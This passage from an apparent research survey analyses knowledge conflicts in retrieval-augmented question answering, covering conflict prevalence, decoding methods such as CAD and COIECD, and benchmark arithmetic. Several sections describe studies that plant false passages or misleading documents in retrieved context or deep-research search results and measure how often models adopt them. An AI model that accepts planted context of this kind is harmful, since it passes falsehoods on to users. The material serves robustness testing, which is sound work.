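Liu and colleagues' figure of 25 percent is the best available estimate of the share of questions with conflicting search results. It covers 1,510 questions, and the share was 29 percent in the training set, 19 percent in the development set and 25 percent in the test set. About 10 percent of questions had at least three different answers. Results conflicted for almost 40 percent of "how" questions and about 20 percent of "who" questions, so the overall rate depends on the mix of questions.

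*Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) estimates how often a statement in Wikipedia contradicts another anywhere in the encyclopedia. The researchers drew 700 single facts at random from the English edition of November 2024. Their system, CLAIRE, uses a language model to search the rest of Wikipedia for contradictory evidence. It flagged 44 of the facts, and people confirmed 23, a rate of 3.3 percent (99 percent confidence interval, 1.6 to 5.0 percent). The researchers treat this rate as a lower bound because CLAIRE may have missed some contradictions.

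They applied the same method to two datasets built from Wikipedia, with these results:

| What was counted | Denominator | Share in conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Questions whose Google results lead to different answers | 1,510 unambiguous questions from AmbigQA | About 25% |
| Facts that another part of Wikipedia contradicts | 700 facts from English Wikipedia | At least 3.3% |
| Answers that some part of Wikipedia contradicts | Question-answer pairs from AmbigQA | 4.0% |
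| Claims labelled as supported that some part of Wikipedia contradicts | Supported claims in FEVEROUS, a fact-checking dataset | 7.3% |

Two of these rates concern questions from AmbigQA, yet one is about six times the other, partly because the web contains many pages that are less reliable than Wikipedia. The definitions also differ. Liu and colleagues count any two different answers as a conflict, while Semnani and colleagues require a contradiction of the accepted answer and may miss some contradictions. The true rate of strict contradiction in search results for such questions could well lie between 4 and 25 percent.

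Many of the contradictions in Wikipedia are small. Semnani and colleagues assembled WikiCollide, a set of 331 contradicted facts and 624 consistent ones. Numerical discrepancies made up 54.7 percent of the contradictions, and in 23 percent of all contradictions the numbers differed by one unit, often a year. In a larger error, a Wikipedia table dates the French duchy of Châtellerault to 23 years before its creation in 1515. The 34.7 percent share of contradicted facts in WikiCollide isn't an estimate of their prevalence in Wikipedia, because the researchers had filtered the facts to find likely contradictions.

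### The price of using real text

Real contradictions take a lot of work to find and check. *ConflictBank* has more than seven million synthetic passages, while WikiContradict has 253 questions, CONFLICTS 458 and QACC 1,510. WhoQA is larger because a program could assemble the questions from Wikidata. *Consensus or Conflict?* gives the cost and labour of building such datasets as one reason researchers often use synthetic data. Small samples make the scores imprecise. Llama-3-70b's 43.8 percent on 48 WikiContradict questions has a 95 percent margin of error of about 14 points, and questions written from the same tag aren't fully independent.

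The labels are also less certain than in a synthetic test. About half of the tags that Hou, Pascale and colleagues checked for *Wikipedia contradict benchmark* were invalid, and people rejected about half of the facts that CLAIRE flagged. Automatic detection can't yet replace human checking. Given one contradicted and one consistent fact from WikiCollide's test set, CLAIRE rates the contradicted one as more suspicious only about 75 percent of the time. Human annotators make mistakes too, as Hou and colleagues acknowledge in the documentation for their data.

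Labels can also go out of date. Semnani and colleagues found that many of the Wikipedia contradictions used in WikiContradict have since been resolved. The saved passages still contradict each other, so the benchmark still works as a reading test. But a model with access to the current Wikipedia might correctly give a single answer and lose points.

Researchers also have little control over what a model already knows about real subjects. When given no passage, the five models in the WikiContradict study each gave at least one of the two accepted answers to between 37.5 and 60.4 percent of the questions. An answer of 761 to the Lusitania question may therefore come from memory rather than from the first passage.

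## Changing the share of conflicting questions in a test set

Accuracy on a mixed test set depends on the share of questions that involve a knowledge conflict. To measure how much, Yuan and colleagues took the Natural Questions items that a model could answer closed-book, added conflicting items in increasing proportions, and plotted exact match against that share.

They did this twice, adding conflicting items to the same non-conflicting items each time. In the real series, the added items were Natural Questions items that the model had answered incorrectly closed-book, with their original passages. In the synthetic series, the added items came from Counterfacts, a set of about 6,000 Natural Questions items with swapped answers. The gold answer is always the one in the passage.

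### The decoding methods

Decoding is the step in which a model turns its probabilities into text. In regular decoding, the model reads the passage and the question, then repeatedly adds the most probable next token.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, introduced context-aware decoding (CAD) for models that pay too little attention to a document. CAD runs the model twice at every step, with and without the passage, and favours the tokens that the passage made more likely:

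score(y) = (1 + α) · logit(y | passage, question) − α · logit(y | question)

Here y is a candidate for the next token, and a logit is the raw score that the model converts into a probability. The weight α sets the strength of the correction, and α = 0 gives regular decoding. Shi and colleagues set α to 1 for conflict tests and 0.5 for summaries. The formula ranks candidates by p_with^(1+α) / p_without^α, where p_with and p_without are their probabilities with and without the passage.

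Suppose a model gives "Germany" a probability of 0.5 and "Taiwan" 0.4 when it reads the Taiwan passage, and 0.9 and 0.01 without the passage. Regular decoding with the passage picks "Germany". With α = 1, CAD scores "Germany" at 0.5²/0.9 = 0.28 and "Taiwan" at 0.4²/0.01 = 16, so it picks "Taiwan".

The same calculation can produce a wrong answer when the passage and the model's memory agree. If "Germany" has a probability of 0.9 both with and without the passage, its score is 0.9. A stray word whose probability rises from 0.0001 without the passage to 0.02 with it scores 0.02²/0.0001 = 4, so it is chosen instead. With α = 0.5, the stray word would score only 0.28 and "Germany" would be chosen, while "Taiwan" would still be chosen in the first case.

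*No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (Tao and Agrawal, 2026) reports an example in which a model was asked who played Dumbledore after the first actor died. The model answered Michael Gambon both from memory and after reading a passage that named him, but with context-aware decoding (CAD) it answered Richard Harris, the first actor.

Yuan and colleagues designed their own method, COIECD (contextual information-entropy constraint decoding), to apply the correction only where there is a conflict. For each candidate token, it compares how surprising the token is given the passage with how uncertain the model was without the passage. If the gap between the two lies within a set band, the candidate counts as non-conflicting, and otherwise as conflicting. The scores are:

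non-conflicting: log p_without + α · (log p_with − log p_without)

conflicting: log p_with + α · (log p_with − log p_without)

Yuan and colleagues set α to 1. The non-conflicting score then reduces to log p_with, which is regular decoding, and the conflicting score becomes CAD at full strength. COIECD as tested therefore applies either regular decoding or full-strength CAD to each candidate token.

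### A straight line between two scores

The table gives the published scores for LLaMA2-13B on the three groups of questions.

| Method | Non-conflicting: EM | F1 | Real conflicts: EM | F1 | Counterfacts: EM | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 73.05 | 85.15 | 38.45 | 54.37 | 61.67 | 62.63 |
| CAD | 67.50 | 79.19 | 40.53 | 57.15 | 68.76 | 71.20 |
| COIECD | 72.37 | 83.75 | 39.88 | 56.59 | 68.30 | 69.33 |

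These scores determine what to expect from any mixture. EM and F1 are averages over questions, and the model answers each question separately, so its answer to one doesn't depend on what else is in the set. If p is the share of conflicting questions, the expected accuracy is

A(p) = (1 − p) · A_non + p · A_conf

where A_non and A_conf are the accuracies on the two groups. The full Natural Questions set provides a check, because it is itself a mixture. For LLaMA2-13B, 76.79 percent of it conflicts, and 0.2321 × 73.05 + 0.7679 × 38.45 = 46.48, which is exactly the published total for regular decoding. The formula also reproduces the totals for CAD (46.79) and COIECD (47.42).

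Accuracy therefore changes linearly with the share of conflicting questions, and the scores at 0% and 100% conflict determine the line. Randomly drawn mixtures will scatter a little around it, but testing them adds no information about the model beyond those two scores. This would no longer hold if researchers retuned α for each mixture, or put several questions in one prompt so that one answer could affect another.

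The next table applies the formula to the published end scores. The intermediate values and all the crossover points below are calculated from the tables in this way, not measured.

| Share of conflicting questions | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular, real conflicts | 73.1 | 64.4 | 55.8 | 47.1 | 38.5 |
| CAD, real conflicts | 67.5 | 60.8 | 54.0 | 47.3 | 40.5 |
| COIECD, real conflicts | 72.4 | 64.2 | 56.1 | 48.0 | 39.9 |
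| Regular, synthetic conflicts | 73.1 | 70.2 | 67.4 | 64.5 | 61.7 |
| CAD, synthetic conflicts | 67.5 | 67.8 | 68.1 | 68.4 | 68.8 |
| COIECD, synthetic conflicts | 72.4 | 71.4 | 70.3 | 69.3 | 68.3 |

With regular decoding, raising the share of questions with real conflicts by 10 percentage points lowers exact match by about 3.5 points, while the same increase in synthetic conflicts lowers it by about 1.1. CAD's accuracy falls steeply as real conflicts are added but rises slightly with synthetic ones.

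### Where CAD overtakes regular decoding

CAD does worse than regular decoding on non-conflicting questions and better on conflicting ones, so the two lines cross. The crossing point is

p* = loss / (loss + gain)

where the loss is the number of points that CAD gives up on non-conflicting questions and the gain is what it adds on conflicting ones. In exact match, the loss is 5.55 points. The gain is 2.08 points on real conflicts and 7.09 on synthetic ones, so CAD moves ahead at about 73 percent real conflict but at only 44 percent synthetic conflict.

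Between those two values, the ranking depends on the kind of conflict. When half the questions conflict, regular decoding leads by 1.7 points with real conflicts, but CAD leads by 0.8 points with synthetic ones. Someone who chose a decoder using the synthetic test would therefore pick the one that does worse on the test with real conflicts.

In the unaltered dataset, 77 percent of the questions involve a conflict, which is just past the crossover. CAD's overall accuracy is therefore 0.3 points higher than regular decoding's, but it is more than five points lower on the questions without a conflict, which make up almost a quarter of the set. Tao and Agrawal warn that averaged accuracy can hide such losses, and they report the two kinds of question separately.

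COIECD has the highest expected score of the three methods when questions with real conflicts make up about 32 to 88 percent of the test set, or when questions with synthetic conflicts make up 9 to 91 percent. At 50 percent real conflict, it leads regular decoding by only 0.4 points, so the main argument for it is that it avoids most of CAD's loss on ordinary questions.

These crossovers are imprecise. If CAD's gain on real conflicts were one point larger or smaller, its crossover with regular decoding would move to 64 or 84 percent. For LLaMA2-7B, the crossover is at 76 percent with real conflicts and 51 percent with synthetic ones, so regular decoding still leads by 0.1 points when half the questions have synthetic conflicts. The gap between real and synthetic conflicts is similar in both models, but the ranking at 50 percent reverses only in the larger one.

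### The same comparison in F1

As the test set goes from no conflicting questions to all conflicting questions, regular decoding loses 34.6 points of exact match with real conflicts and 11.4 with synthetic ones, about three times as many. In F1, it loses 30.8 and 22.5 points, only 1.4 times as many. Yuan and colleagues suggest that real conflicts may be more challenging or nuanced. The F1 scores suggest that the format of the answers explains part of the gap.

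F1 exceeds exact match by 12.1 points on the non-conflicting questions and by 15.9 on the real conflicts, so many answers in both sets match the gold answer only in part. On Counterfacts, the difference is 1.0 point, because almost every answer is either exactly right or shares no words with the gold answer. This is probably because Counterfacts keeps only questions with named-entity answers and has one inserted string as the gold answer. As synthetic conflicts replace ordinary questions, the test set contains more contradictions, but the model loses fewer points for wording. These two effects partly cancel in exact match, which therefore understates how much synthetic conflict lowers accuracy.

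GPT-4 shows a similar pattern. Its exact match falls by 43.4 points with real conflicts and 13.8 with synthetic ones. The difference is smaller in F1, which falls by 35.0 and 18.6 points, respectively.

Some difference in F1 remains, perhaps because questions that a model fails closed-book are also harder in other ways. The slope of the real series therefore combines the effects of difficulty and contradiction. Yuan and colleagues did not select the Counterfacts items by closed-book failure, but count them all as conflicting because a randomly inserted answer is unlikely to be what the model remembers.

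The crossover points depend less on the measure. In F1, CAD overtakes regular decoding for LLaMA2-13B when 68 percent of the questions conflict if the conflicts are real, and when 41 percent do if they are synthetic. So when half the questions conflict, regular decoding still scores higher with real conflicts and CAD scores higher with synthetic ones.

### Where the text and the tables disagree

Yuan and colleagues' description of the real series contradicts their table on two points. They write that CAD has the lowest accuracy at every level of conflict, but in the table it has the highest at 100 percent, and they report in an appendix that it beats regular decoding there by 2.08 points. They also write that COIECD's accuracy declines most slowly, but in the table CAD loses the least between the lowest and highest levels of conflict, at 27.0 points, compared with 32.5 for COIECD and 34.6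 for regular decoding.

A different value of α could explain the contradiction. The paper's tuning results include CAD as a special case of COIECD. At α = 0.5, CAD scores 46.79 on Natural Questions, the same as in the main table. At α = 1, it scores 35.75, about 11 points below regular decoding. The table's results on real data therefore seem to use α = 0.5, while the plotted curves may use α = 1, though the paper doesn't confirm this.

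The synthetic crossover also depends on α. Yuan and colleagues note that CAD needs α = 0.5 on realistic data and α = 1 on Counterfacts. If they followed this rule, the line from 67.50 to 68.76 connects scores from two different settings of α. With α = 1 throughout, CAD would probably start well below 67.50 and overtake regular decoding only when more than 44 percent of the questions conflict. An operator could get both scores only by knowing in advance which questions conflict.

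### FLAN-T5 and OPT

The pattern for LLaMA2 doesn't extend to the other two model families. With regular decoding, FLAN-T5-3B's exact match score is 52.2 on its non-conflicting questions, 45.2 on real conflicts and 74.6 on Counterfacts, so it rises by 22 points as synthetic conflicts replace non-conflicting questions. Contradicting a model's memory is unlikely to make it more accurate, and F1 rises by only 3 points, from 72.7 to 75.7, which again suggests that the answers in Counterfacts are easier to match exactly.

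For this model, CAD scores below regular decoding in exact match on all three groups, so it stays below at any share of conflicting questions. Shi and colleagues also found FLAN-T5 to be an exception. CAD improved the other six models they tested on both ordinary and swapped Natural Questions, but lowered FLAN-T5-11B from 85.5 to 82.5 on the ordinary ones. They attribute the drop to the model's training, which included Natural Questions.

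The two papers still report opposite effects of CAD on the larger FLAN-T5. On swapped answers, Shi and colleagues report that CAD raised the model's exact match from 73.0 to 77.1, while Yuan and colleagues report a fall from 71.8 to 67.4. Both test sets come from the entity-substitution method of Longpre and colleagues, so the difference is probably due to the prompts, the value of α or the selection of items.

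OPT-6.7B appears to improve from 12.4 to 19.8 as real conflict increases, but its non-conflicting group is too small for the first figure to be reliable. OPT-13B has roughly 110 non-conflicting questions and scores 40.6 percent exact match on them, which is more like LLaMA2. Its score falls to 20.7 percent on real conflicts and 19.6 percent on Counterfacts, so synthetic conflict harms its accuracy slightly more than real conflict does.

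### The calculation on newer models

Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2024), in *AdaCAD*, tested Llama3-70B on a set split evenly between conflicting and non-conflicting questions. The conflicting half came from NQ-Swap, another set of Natural Questions items with swapped answers. For the other half, they asked the model 500 questions closed-book and put its answers into the passages, whether or not they were true. This ensures that the passage agrees with the model's memory, which a correct closed-book answer guarantees less strictly.

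Regular decoding scored 88.2 on questions without conflict and 51.6 on questions with it, while CAD scored 64.0 and 79.6. CAD has the higher average, 71.8 against 69.9, when the two kinds of question are weighted equally. The methods would tie if about 46 percent of the questions conflicted, and at 40 percent regular decoding would lead by 3.3 points.

AdaCAD, the paper's own method, replaces the fixed α with a weight that grows with the difference between the model's predictions with and without the passage. It scored 86.4 on questions without conflict and 62.8 on questions with conflict, for an average of 74.6. CAD would score higher than AdaCAD if more than 57 percent of the questions had conflict. COIECD scored below regular decoding on both halves of the test set (83.6 and 50.8), so it would score below regular decoding here at any share of conflicting questions.

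*Accept or Repair* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses more closely matched test sets for the two ends of the range. It tests six Qwen3, Llama-3.1 and Mistral models on NQ-Swap and on the original passages and answers for the same questions. With plain sampling, the average F1 was 76.0 on the originals and 56.9 on the swapped versions.

In Wang and colleagues' tests, by contrast, all four base models scored higher in exact match on NQ-Swap than on the ordinary Natural Questions set. Llama2-13B, for example, scored 54.9 on NQ-Swap and 44.3 on Natural Questions. The measures and models differ between the two papers, but a reversal this large suggests that comparing unmatched sets of questions can completely hide the effect of conflict.

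The table shows the crossover between CAD and ordinary decoding in each study.

| Models and source | Test sets | Measure | CAD's loss without conflict | CAD's gain with conflict | Crossover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-13B, Yuan and colleagues | Natural Questions, real conflicts | EM | 5.6 | 2.1 | 73% |
| LLaMA2-13B, Yuan and colleagues | Natural Questions and Counterfacts | EM | 5.6 | 7.1 | 44% |
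| Llama3-70B, Wang and colleagues | Passages with the model's own answers, and NQ-Swap | EM | 24.2 | 28.0 | 46% |
| Six models, Lee and colleagues | Original and swapped versions of the same questions | F1 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 39% |
| Six models, Lee and colleagues | All three ordinary and both counterfactual tasks | F1 or accuracy | 2.1 | 7.8 | 21% |

The synthetic crossovers on Natural Questions fall between 39 and 46 percent, although CAD's losses range from 3.5 to 24.2 points. The similarity of the crossovers may be a coincidence, since the studies use different models and weights. The 21 percent figure also covers other datasets, including multiple-choice science questions on which CAD did especially well.

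Lee and colleagues also found that CAD turned 12.2 percent of correct answers on ordinary passages into errors. Their own method, which keeps any answer that appears in the passage and uses CAD only to repair the rest, did this to almost none. It beat plain sampling by 2.2 points on original passages and 8.3 points on swapped ones. A method that is more accurate on both kinds of passage is also more accurate on any mixture of them, so its ranking doesn't depend on an estimate of the conflict share.

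Khandelwal, Gupta and Agrawal (2025), in *CoCoA*, report similar gains on both datasets for another adaptive decoder. With Llama3-8B, CoCoA raised exact match from 44.6 to 49.3 on Natural Questions and from 47.8 to 79.2 on NQ-Swap. But when Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, tested it with Llama3-8B on Natural Questions, it scored 22.2, against 31.6 for regular decoding. The results may differ because the original paper defines CoCoA as a blend of the predictions with and without the passage, while Jiang and colleagues treat it as a method that, like CAD, extrapolates beyond the prediction with the passage.

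### Mixtures that include false passages

Jiang and colleagues divide questions into three groups for each model, according to whether the model and the passage are right. In the correction group, the model is wrong and the passage is right, as in Yuan and colleagues' real conflicts. In the agreement group, both are right. In the resistance group, the model is right and the passage has been edited to give a false answer, but the true answer is still scored as correct. Switching from regular decoding to CAD at α = 1 lowered Llama3-8B's exact match from 59.5 to 21.8 on the correction group and from 64.8 to 21.3 on the agreement group, so regular decoding scores higher on any mixture of these two groups.

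CAD often failed here by changing the length of a correct answer. Llama3-8B copied a whole sentence about Sudan's pyramids when the answer was "Sudan", and Qwen2.5-7B shortened "Alexander Fleming" to "Alexander". Both answers score zero under exact match, which helps explain why CAD's results vary so much between studies with different prompts and weights.

With three groups, the weighted average needs three shares:

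A = c · A_correction + r · A_resistance + a · A_agreement, with c + r + a = 1

The total conflict share, c + r, no longer determines the score. Two test sets could each have 50 percent conflicting questions, with passages that correct the model in the first set and mislead it in the second. A model would score higher by following the passages in the first set and by keeping its own answers in the second.

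Jiang and colleagues use 400 questions from each group, so a third of the questions behind their headline score come with a false passage. Their decoder relies more on the model's memory when the model was more confident without the passage. It raises Mistral-7B's headline score from 59.8 to 64.2. All of the gain comes from the resistance group, where accuracy rises from 5.3 to 22.5, while accuracy falls slightly in the other two groups. If those two groups stay equal in size, the decoder improves the overall score only when false passages accompany more than about 10 percent of the questions.

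### Averages over several benchmarks

An average over datasets can also mix conflicting and ordinary questions, even if nobody chose their shares deliberately. Wang and colleagues report average exact match on six datasets, one of which is NQ-Swap. For Llama3-8B, AdaCAD raises this average from 60.4 with regular decoding to 62.5. Without NQ-Swap, AdaCAD lowers the average from 62.9 to 62.6. The improvement for this model comes entirely from the one dataset in which every passage has a swapped answer, so a reader with mostly ordinary questions would have no reason to switch to AdaCAD.

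Weighted averages can also reveal inconsistent figures. *FIDES* reports that CAD raises LLaMA3-8B's exact match on NQ-Swap from 70.2 to 81.6 when the passage is present, but lowers the overall figure from 34.5 to 30.3. The paper describes running each item both with and without its passage. If the two groups were equal in size, CAD's overall score would be at least 40.8, even if it got every item without a passage wrong. Either the groups differ in size or the two figures use different scoring rules, and the overall figure is hard to interpret without knowing which.

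## Changing the share of conflicting passages within one question

In a mixed test set, the model answers each question separately, so overall accuracy is a weighted average of its accuracy on each type of question. When one question comes with several passages, the model reads them together and gives a single answer. How quickly accuracy falls as more of these passages become false depends on how the model combines them, so researchers have to measure accuracy across the full range of shares.

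### Three imaginary readers

Suppose a question comes with five passages. Each gives either the true answer or the same false one, and the chance that any one of them is false is s. Now take three imaginary readers (a reader is the model that turns passages into an answer). One repeats the answer of a passage picked at random, one gives the answer that most passages support, and one repeats the false answer if even a single passage contains it. Their chances of being right are:

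random passage: 1 − s

majority: (1 − s)⁵ + 5s(1 − s)⁴ + 10s²(1 − s)³

any false passage wins: (1 − s)⁵

The table shows the results in percent. They are an illustration, not measurements of any model.

| Chance that each passage is false | 0% | 15% | 25% | 35% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random passage | 100 | 85 | 75 | 65 | 50 |
| Majority | 100 | 97 | 90 | 76 | 50 |
| Any false passage wins | 100 | 44 | 24 | 12 | 3 |

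When 35 percent of the passages conflict, the same passages give accuracies of 65, 76 and 12 percent. As that share rises, the first accuracy falls in a straight line, the second falls slowly and then faster, and the third drops sharply at once and then levels off.

As in the earlier example with ten passages per question, accuracy also depends on how the false passages are spread across questions. If every question has exactly one false passage in five, the majority reader scores 100 percent and the most gullible reader scores 0. If each passage instead has a 20 percent chance of being false, the majority reader scores 94 percent and the most gullible reader scores 33. The random reader scores 80 percent either way.

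Real models add two complications. They can answer from memory, and many of the passages they receive contain no answer at all.

### Five passages from Wikipedia

Hong and colleagues gave two models five passages per question and counted the original answer as correct. They told the first model, GPT-3.5, to use both the passages and its own knowledge. The second, FiD (Fusion-in-Decoder), is a fine-tuned reader based on T5 that encodes each passage separately and then writes one answer from all of them. In one test, the researchers altered some of the passages by entity substitution, and in another they used the passages GPT-4 had written for MacNoise.

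The table gives exact match on 256 development questions from Natural Questions. The second row is calculated from the paper's counts.

| Share of all passages altered | 0% | 15% | 25% | 35% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answer-bearing passages altered | 0% | 31% | 51% | 74% |
| GPT-3.5, entity swaps | 50.4 | 40.2 | 31.3 | 22.7 |
| GPT-3.5, MacNoise | 50.4 | 28.5 | 23.8 | 16.0 |
| FiD, entity swaps | 62.5 | 44.5 | 41.8 | 28.1 |
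| FiD, MacNoise | 62.5 | 50.8 | 39.1 | 28.5 |

GPT-3.5 lost about 28 points to swaps and 34 to MacNoise. Most of the difference arose at the lowest level of alteration, where it lost 10 points to swaps and 22 to MacNoise. FiD lost 34 points to each. Small bumps in these curves don't mean much, since a score on 256 questions has a margin of error of about six points. For example, FiD's swap curve looks almost flat between 15 and 25 percent, but its score on the full test set of 1,830 questions fell 7.7 points over the same step.

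GPT-3.5 scored 32.0 closed-book. With MacNoise passages, it scored lower than that once 15 percent of the passages were altered. With swaps, it fell below its closed-book score by less than a point at 25 percent and by 9 points at 35 percent. On TriviaQA, it scored 64.1 closed-book, 71.9 with unaltered passages and 60.9 with 15 percent MacNoise. FiD scored only 12.1 closed-book on Natural Questions, so it did better with even heavily altered passages than with none. The share of altered passages at which retrieval starts to lower accuracy therefore depends on the model's closed-book accuracy as well as on the passages.

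#### What 35 percent means here

The percentages in the top row understate the amount of conflict, because the researchers could alter only passages that contain the answer. At the "35 percent" level, the average question had 1.8 passages with a false answer and 0.6 with the true one. Most of the other passages contained no answer, so they lowered the percentage but did little to support the true one. A reader that followed the majority of passages that contained an answer would usually have been wrong.

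Altering a passage removes a true answer as well as adding a false one. If a question has two answer-bearing passages and each has a 75 percent chance of being altered, there is a 56 percent chance that neither still contains the true answer. Some of the fall in accuracy therefore comes from missing evidence, and even a system that detected every falsehood couldn't recover that loss unless it already had the answer.

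As a rough baseline, a model that picked at random among the answer-bearing passages would keep about 69, 49 and 26 percent of its original accuracy at the three levels. For GPT-3.5, that means scores of 35, 25 and 13. Its actual scores were well above these with swaps, but with MacNoise they were 28.5, 23.8 and 16.0, which is below the baseline at the first two levels and slightly above it at the third. FiD beat its own baseline of 43, 31 and 16 with both kinds of passage. Neither model was as easily misled as the label "35 percent" suggests. The calculation assumes that the models' correct answers originally came from the passages, which isn't always true of GPT-3.5.

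The accuracy curve changes when a model combines the same passages differently. When Hong and colleagues trained FiD to detect altered passages as well as answer questions, its score at the highest level of swaps rose from 28.1 to 38.3. Adding the detector's output to GPT-3.5's prompt raised its score from 22.7 to 27.3, still below its closed-book score. Asking GPT-3.5 to find the altered passages by itself gave 21.5, slightly below the 22.7 it scored without that request.

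### A hundred passages

Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, tested a larger FiD model that reads 100 passages per question. On Natural Questions, an average of 16.7 of these passages mention the answer. The researchers replaced the answer in a fraction of those, so their percentages exclude passages that don't mention it. They used only questions the model had answered correctly, so accuracy starts at 100 percent.

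The table shows how often FiD gave each answer on a subset of 448 questions when the researchers randomly chose which passages to alter.

| Share of answer-bearing passages altered | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original answer | 74.9% | 51.8% | 27.9% | 2.4% |
| Substituted answer | 6.4% | 24.7% | 43.0% | 65.3% |

FiD gave the original answer at a rate almost equal to that answer's share of the passages, as the random reader would. It gave the substitute less often than the substitute's share. When half the passages were altered, it gave the original answer twice as often as the substitute, and on TriviaQA almost four times as often (59 against 15 percent). Chen and colleagues conclude that the model uses its parametric knowledge to decide between conflicting passages, although it almost never uses that knowledge when every passage is altered.

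Memory probably explains only part of this preference. Even when no passage gave the original answer, FiD gave the substitute only 65 percent of the time, perhaps because a random name often fits its passage badly. Half of 65 is about 33, so the 25 percent measured at an even split leaves only a fairly small difference for memory to explain. At that split, the memorization ratio was 70.9 for questions whose answers had appeared in fine-tuning and 61.8 for the rest. The model thus favoured the original more when it had seen the answer in fine-tuning, but it also favoured the original when it hadn't.

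The straight line also doesn't show how few passages FiD relied on. When the researchers altered every answer-bearing passage except the one FiD attended to most while writing its answer, it still gave the original answer 41 percent of the time and the substitute 33 percent. With three passages spared, it gave the original answer 69 percent of the time, and with five, 79 percent. Randomly altering three quarters of the passages left about four intact, but FiD then gave the original answer only 28 percent of the time, less often than when only the most-attended passage was spared.

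This comparison is slightly biased towards the spared passages, because the attention scores come from questions that FiD had answered correctly. But the search engine's ranking gave a similar result. Altering the quarter of passages ranked highest by either measure made FiD switch its answer in about 30 percent of cases, compared with 8 percent for a random quarter.

An operator couldn't have used FiD's confidence to tell how much of the context was false. The probability FiD assigned to the correct answer fell in 48 percent of cases when a quarter of the passages were altered and in 52 percent when all of them were.

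### One false passage added to five others

In *Toward Robust RALMs*, Park and Lee (2024) left the retrieved passages unaltered and added a false one at a random position among the top five. A language model wrote the false passage to support a wrong answer similar to the right one. Because they removed no true evidence, any loss of accuracy must come from the added passage.

On Natural Questions, the eight models kept between 58 percent (Gemma 7B) and 83 percent (Qwen1.5 72B) of the answers they had got right. GPT-4o-mini kept 75 percent. The models switched to the planted answer in 12 to 33 percent of cases and to some other answer in 5 to 11 percent. Any extra text can change a model's answers, but in a related test with a different prompt, seven of the models kept 91 to 97 percent of their correct answers after the researchers added a random passage. Most of the loss therefore seems to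 come from the contradiction.

### From no false documents to three

Several 2026 studies set the number of false documents rather than their percentage. Yigit-Sert gave GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.1-8B three passages per question, of which none, one, two or all three were false. Yigit-Sert took the questions from TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions, and told the models to choose the most reliable information if passages conflicted. The study measured the override rate, which is the share of a model's correct closed-book answers that became wrong when it was given the passages.

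Fasolino (2026), in *In RAG We Trust?*, also used three passages and a compressed version of the same Llama model, but told it to answer only from the passages. A program changed names or numbers in the passages, or inserted a negation. Fasolino measured how many answers that were right with the original passages became wrong with the altered ones.

In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested deep-research systems, which run many searches and then write a long report. They added up to five misleading documents to the search results for each of 100 tasks and counted the reports that endorsed the false conclusion. Their main figures are averages over six combinations of software and language model.

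| False documents | GPT-4o, Yigit-Sert | LLaMA-3.1-8B, Yigit-Sert | Llama 3.1 8B, Fasolino | Six deep-research systems, Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.8% | 41.7% | 0.4% | 0% |
| 1 | 41.9% | 47.9% | 35.7% | 54.7% |
| 2 | 45.9% | 58.3% | 54.0% | 59.5% |
| 3 | 56.8% | 56.3% | 72.0% | 61.0% |

The starting points differ mainly because the studies count different things. Yigit-Sert's rates include the harm done by genuine passages, and they rise above that baseline by 19 points for GPT-4o and about 15 for LLaMA. Fasolino compares clean and altered passages directly, which removes this baseline.

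Yigit-Sert's curves are also based on few questions. GPT-4o's four rates correspond to 28, 31, 34 and 42 errors on 74 questions, so the first false passage added three errors. The slight fall at the end of the LLaMA column reflects a difference of one question. (The paper reports that LLaMA answered 49 questions correctly closed-book, but the rates fit a total of 48.) Accuracy differed across the four conditions for both models in a statistical test, but the data can't show whether the curve bends at one false passage or at two.

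#### Why two Llama curves differ

Fasolino's curve rises far more steeply than Yigit-Sert's, although both studies gave a Llama 3.1 8B model three passages. The instructions probably explain much of the difference. Fasolino's model answered 83.7 percent of the questions correctly without passages, but it always declined to answer when given three true but irrelevant passages and told to use only those. An instruction like this prevents a model from using its memory to resist a false passage.

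Many of its errors were also refusals. With three altered passages, the model declined to give a definite answer 63 percent of the time, and only 15 percent of its answers contained a planted falsehood. The 72 percent in the table therefore measures lost answers and greatly overstates how often the model accepted the false text.

The number of altered passages also needs checking. When the program tried to change numbers in all three passages, it succeeded in only 6 percent of cases, because most passages had no suitable number. Fasolino therefore sorted the results by how many passages were actually altered. This is more accurate than sorting by the intended number, but the rows then contain different questions, which may account for some of the slope. In the first row, where no passage was altered, the model declined to commit to an answer in 31 percent of cases, compared with 12 percent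 in a separate run on all the questions with clean passages. An earlier version of the study had a worse problem. Its formula always altered at least one passage, so the supposedly clean baseline contained a false one.

#### Why the deep-research curve levels off

The deep-research systems went from 0 to 54.7 percent with one misleading document, then barely changed with more, reaching 60.3 percent with four and 58.3 percent with five. This pattern looks most like that of the imaginary reader that believes any false passage, except that it levels off at about 60 percent instead of 100.

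Zhu and colleagues separately measured how often a system retrieved a misleading document and how often it then adopted the document's conclusion. With up to three misleading documents available, WebThinker running the Intern-S1-Pro model retrieved at least one in 72 percent of tasks and adopted the conclusion in 76 percent of those, or 55 percent of all tasks. With Qwen3.5, it retrieved at least one in 98 percent of tasks but adopted the conclusion in only 51 percent of those, or 50 percent of all tasks. Similar totals can therefore have different causes, and a better search filter would help the Qwen3.5 system only if it removed nearly all the misleading documents.

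The zero at the start of the curve is less informative than it looks. One of the false conclusions is that the chemistry program Gaussian 23 has a new keyword that solves a modelling problem, and that 92 percent of research groups in the field have adopted it. A system is unlikely to invent this by itself. Sources that deny it are also hard to find, since few people write about features that don't exist. When the false claim is a date or name, the other search results usually contain the correct one, so one false document might do less harm.

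Google's Gemini Deep Research showed a different pattern. It adopted the false conclusion in 27 percent of tasks with one document, 54 percent with three, and between 50 and 56 percent with more than three. Zhu and colleagues had to supply the documents as local files because they couldn't alter its search results, so the difference may come from the system or from the way it received the documents.

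### Separating count, order and quality from share

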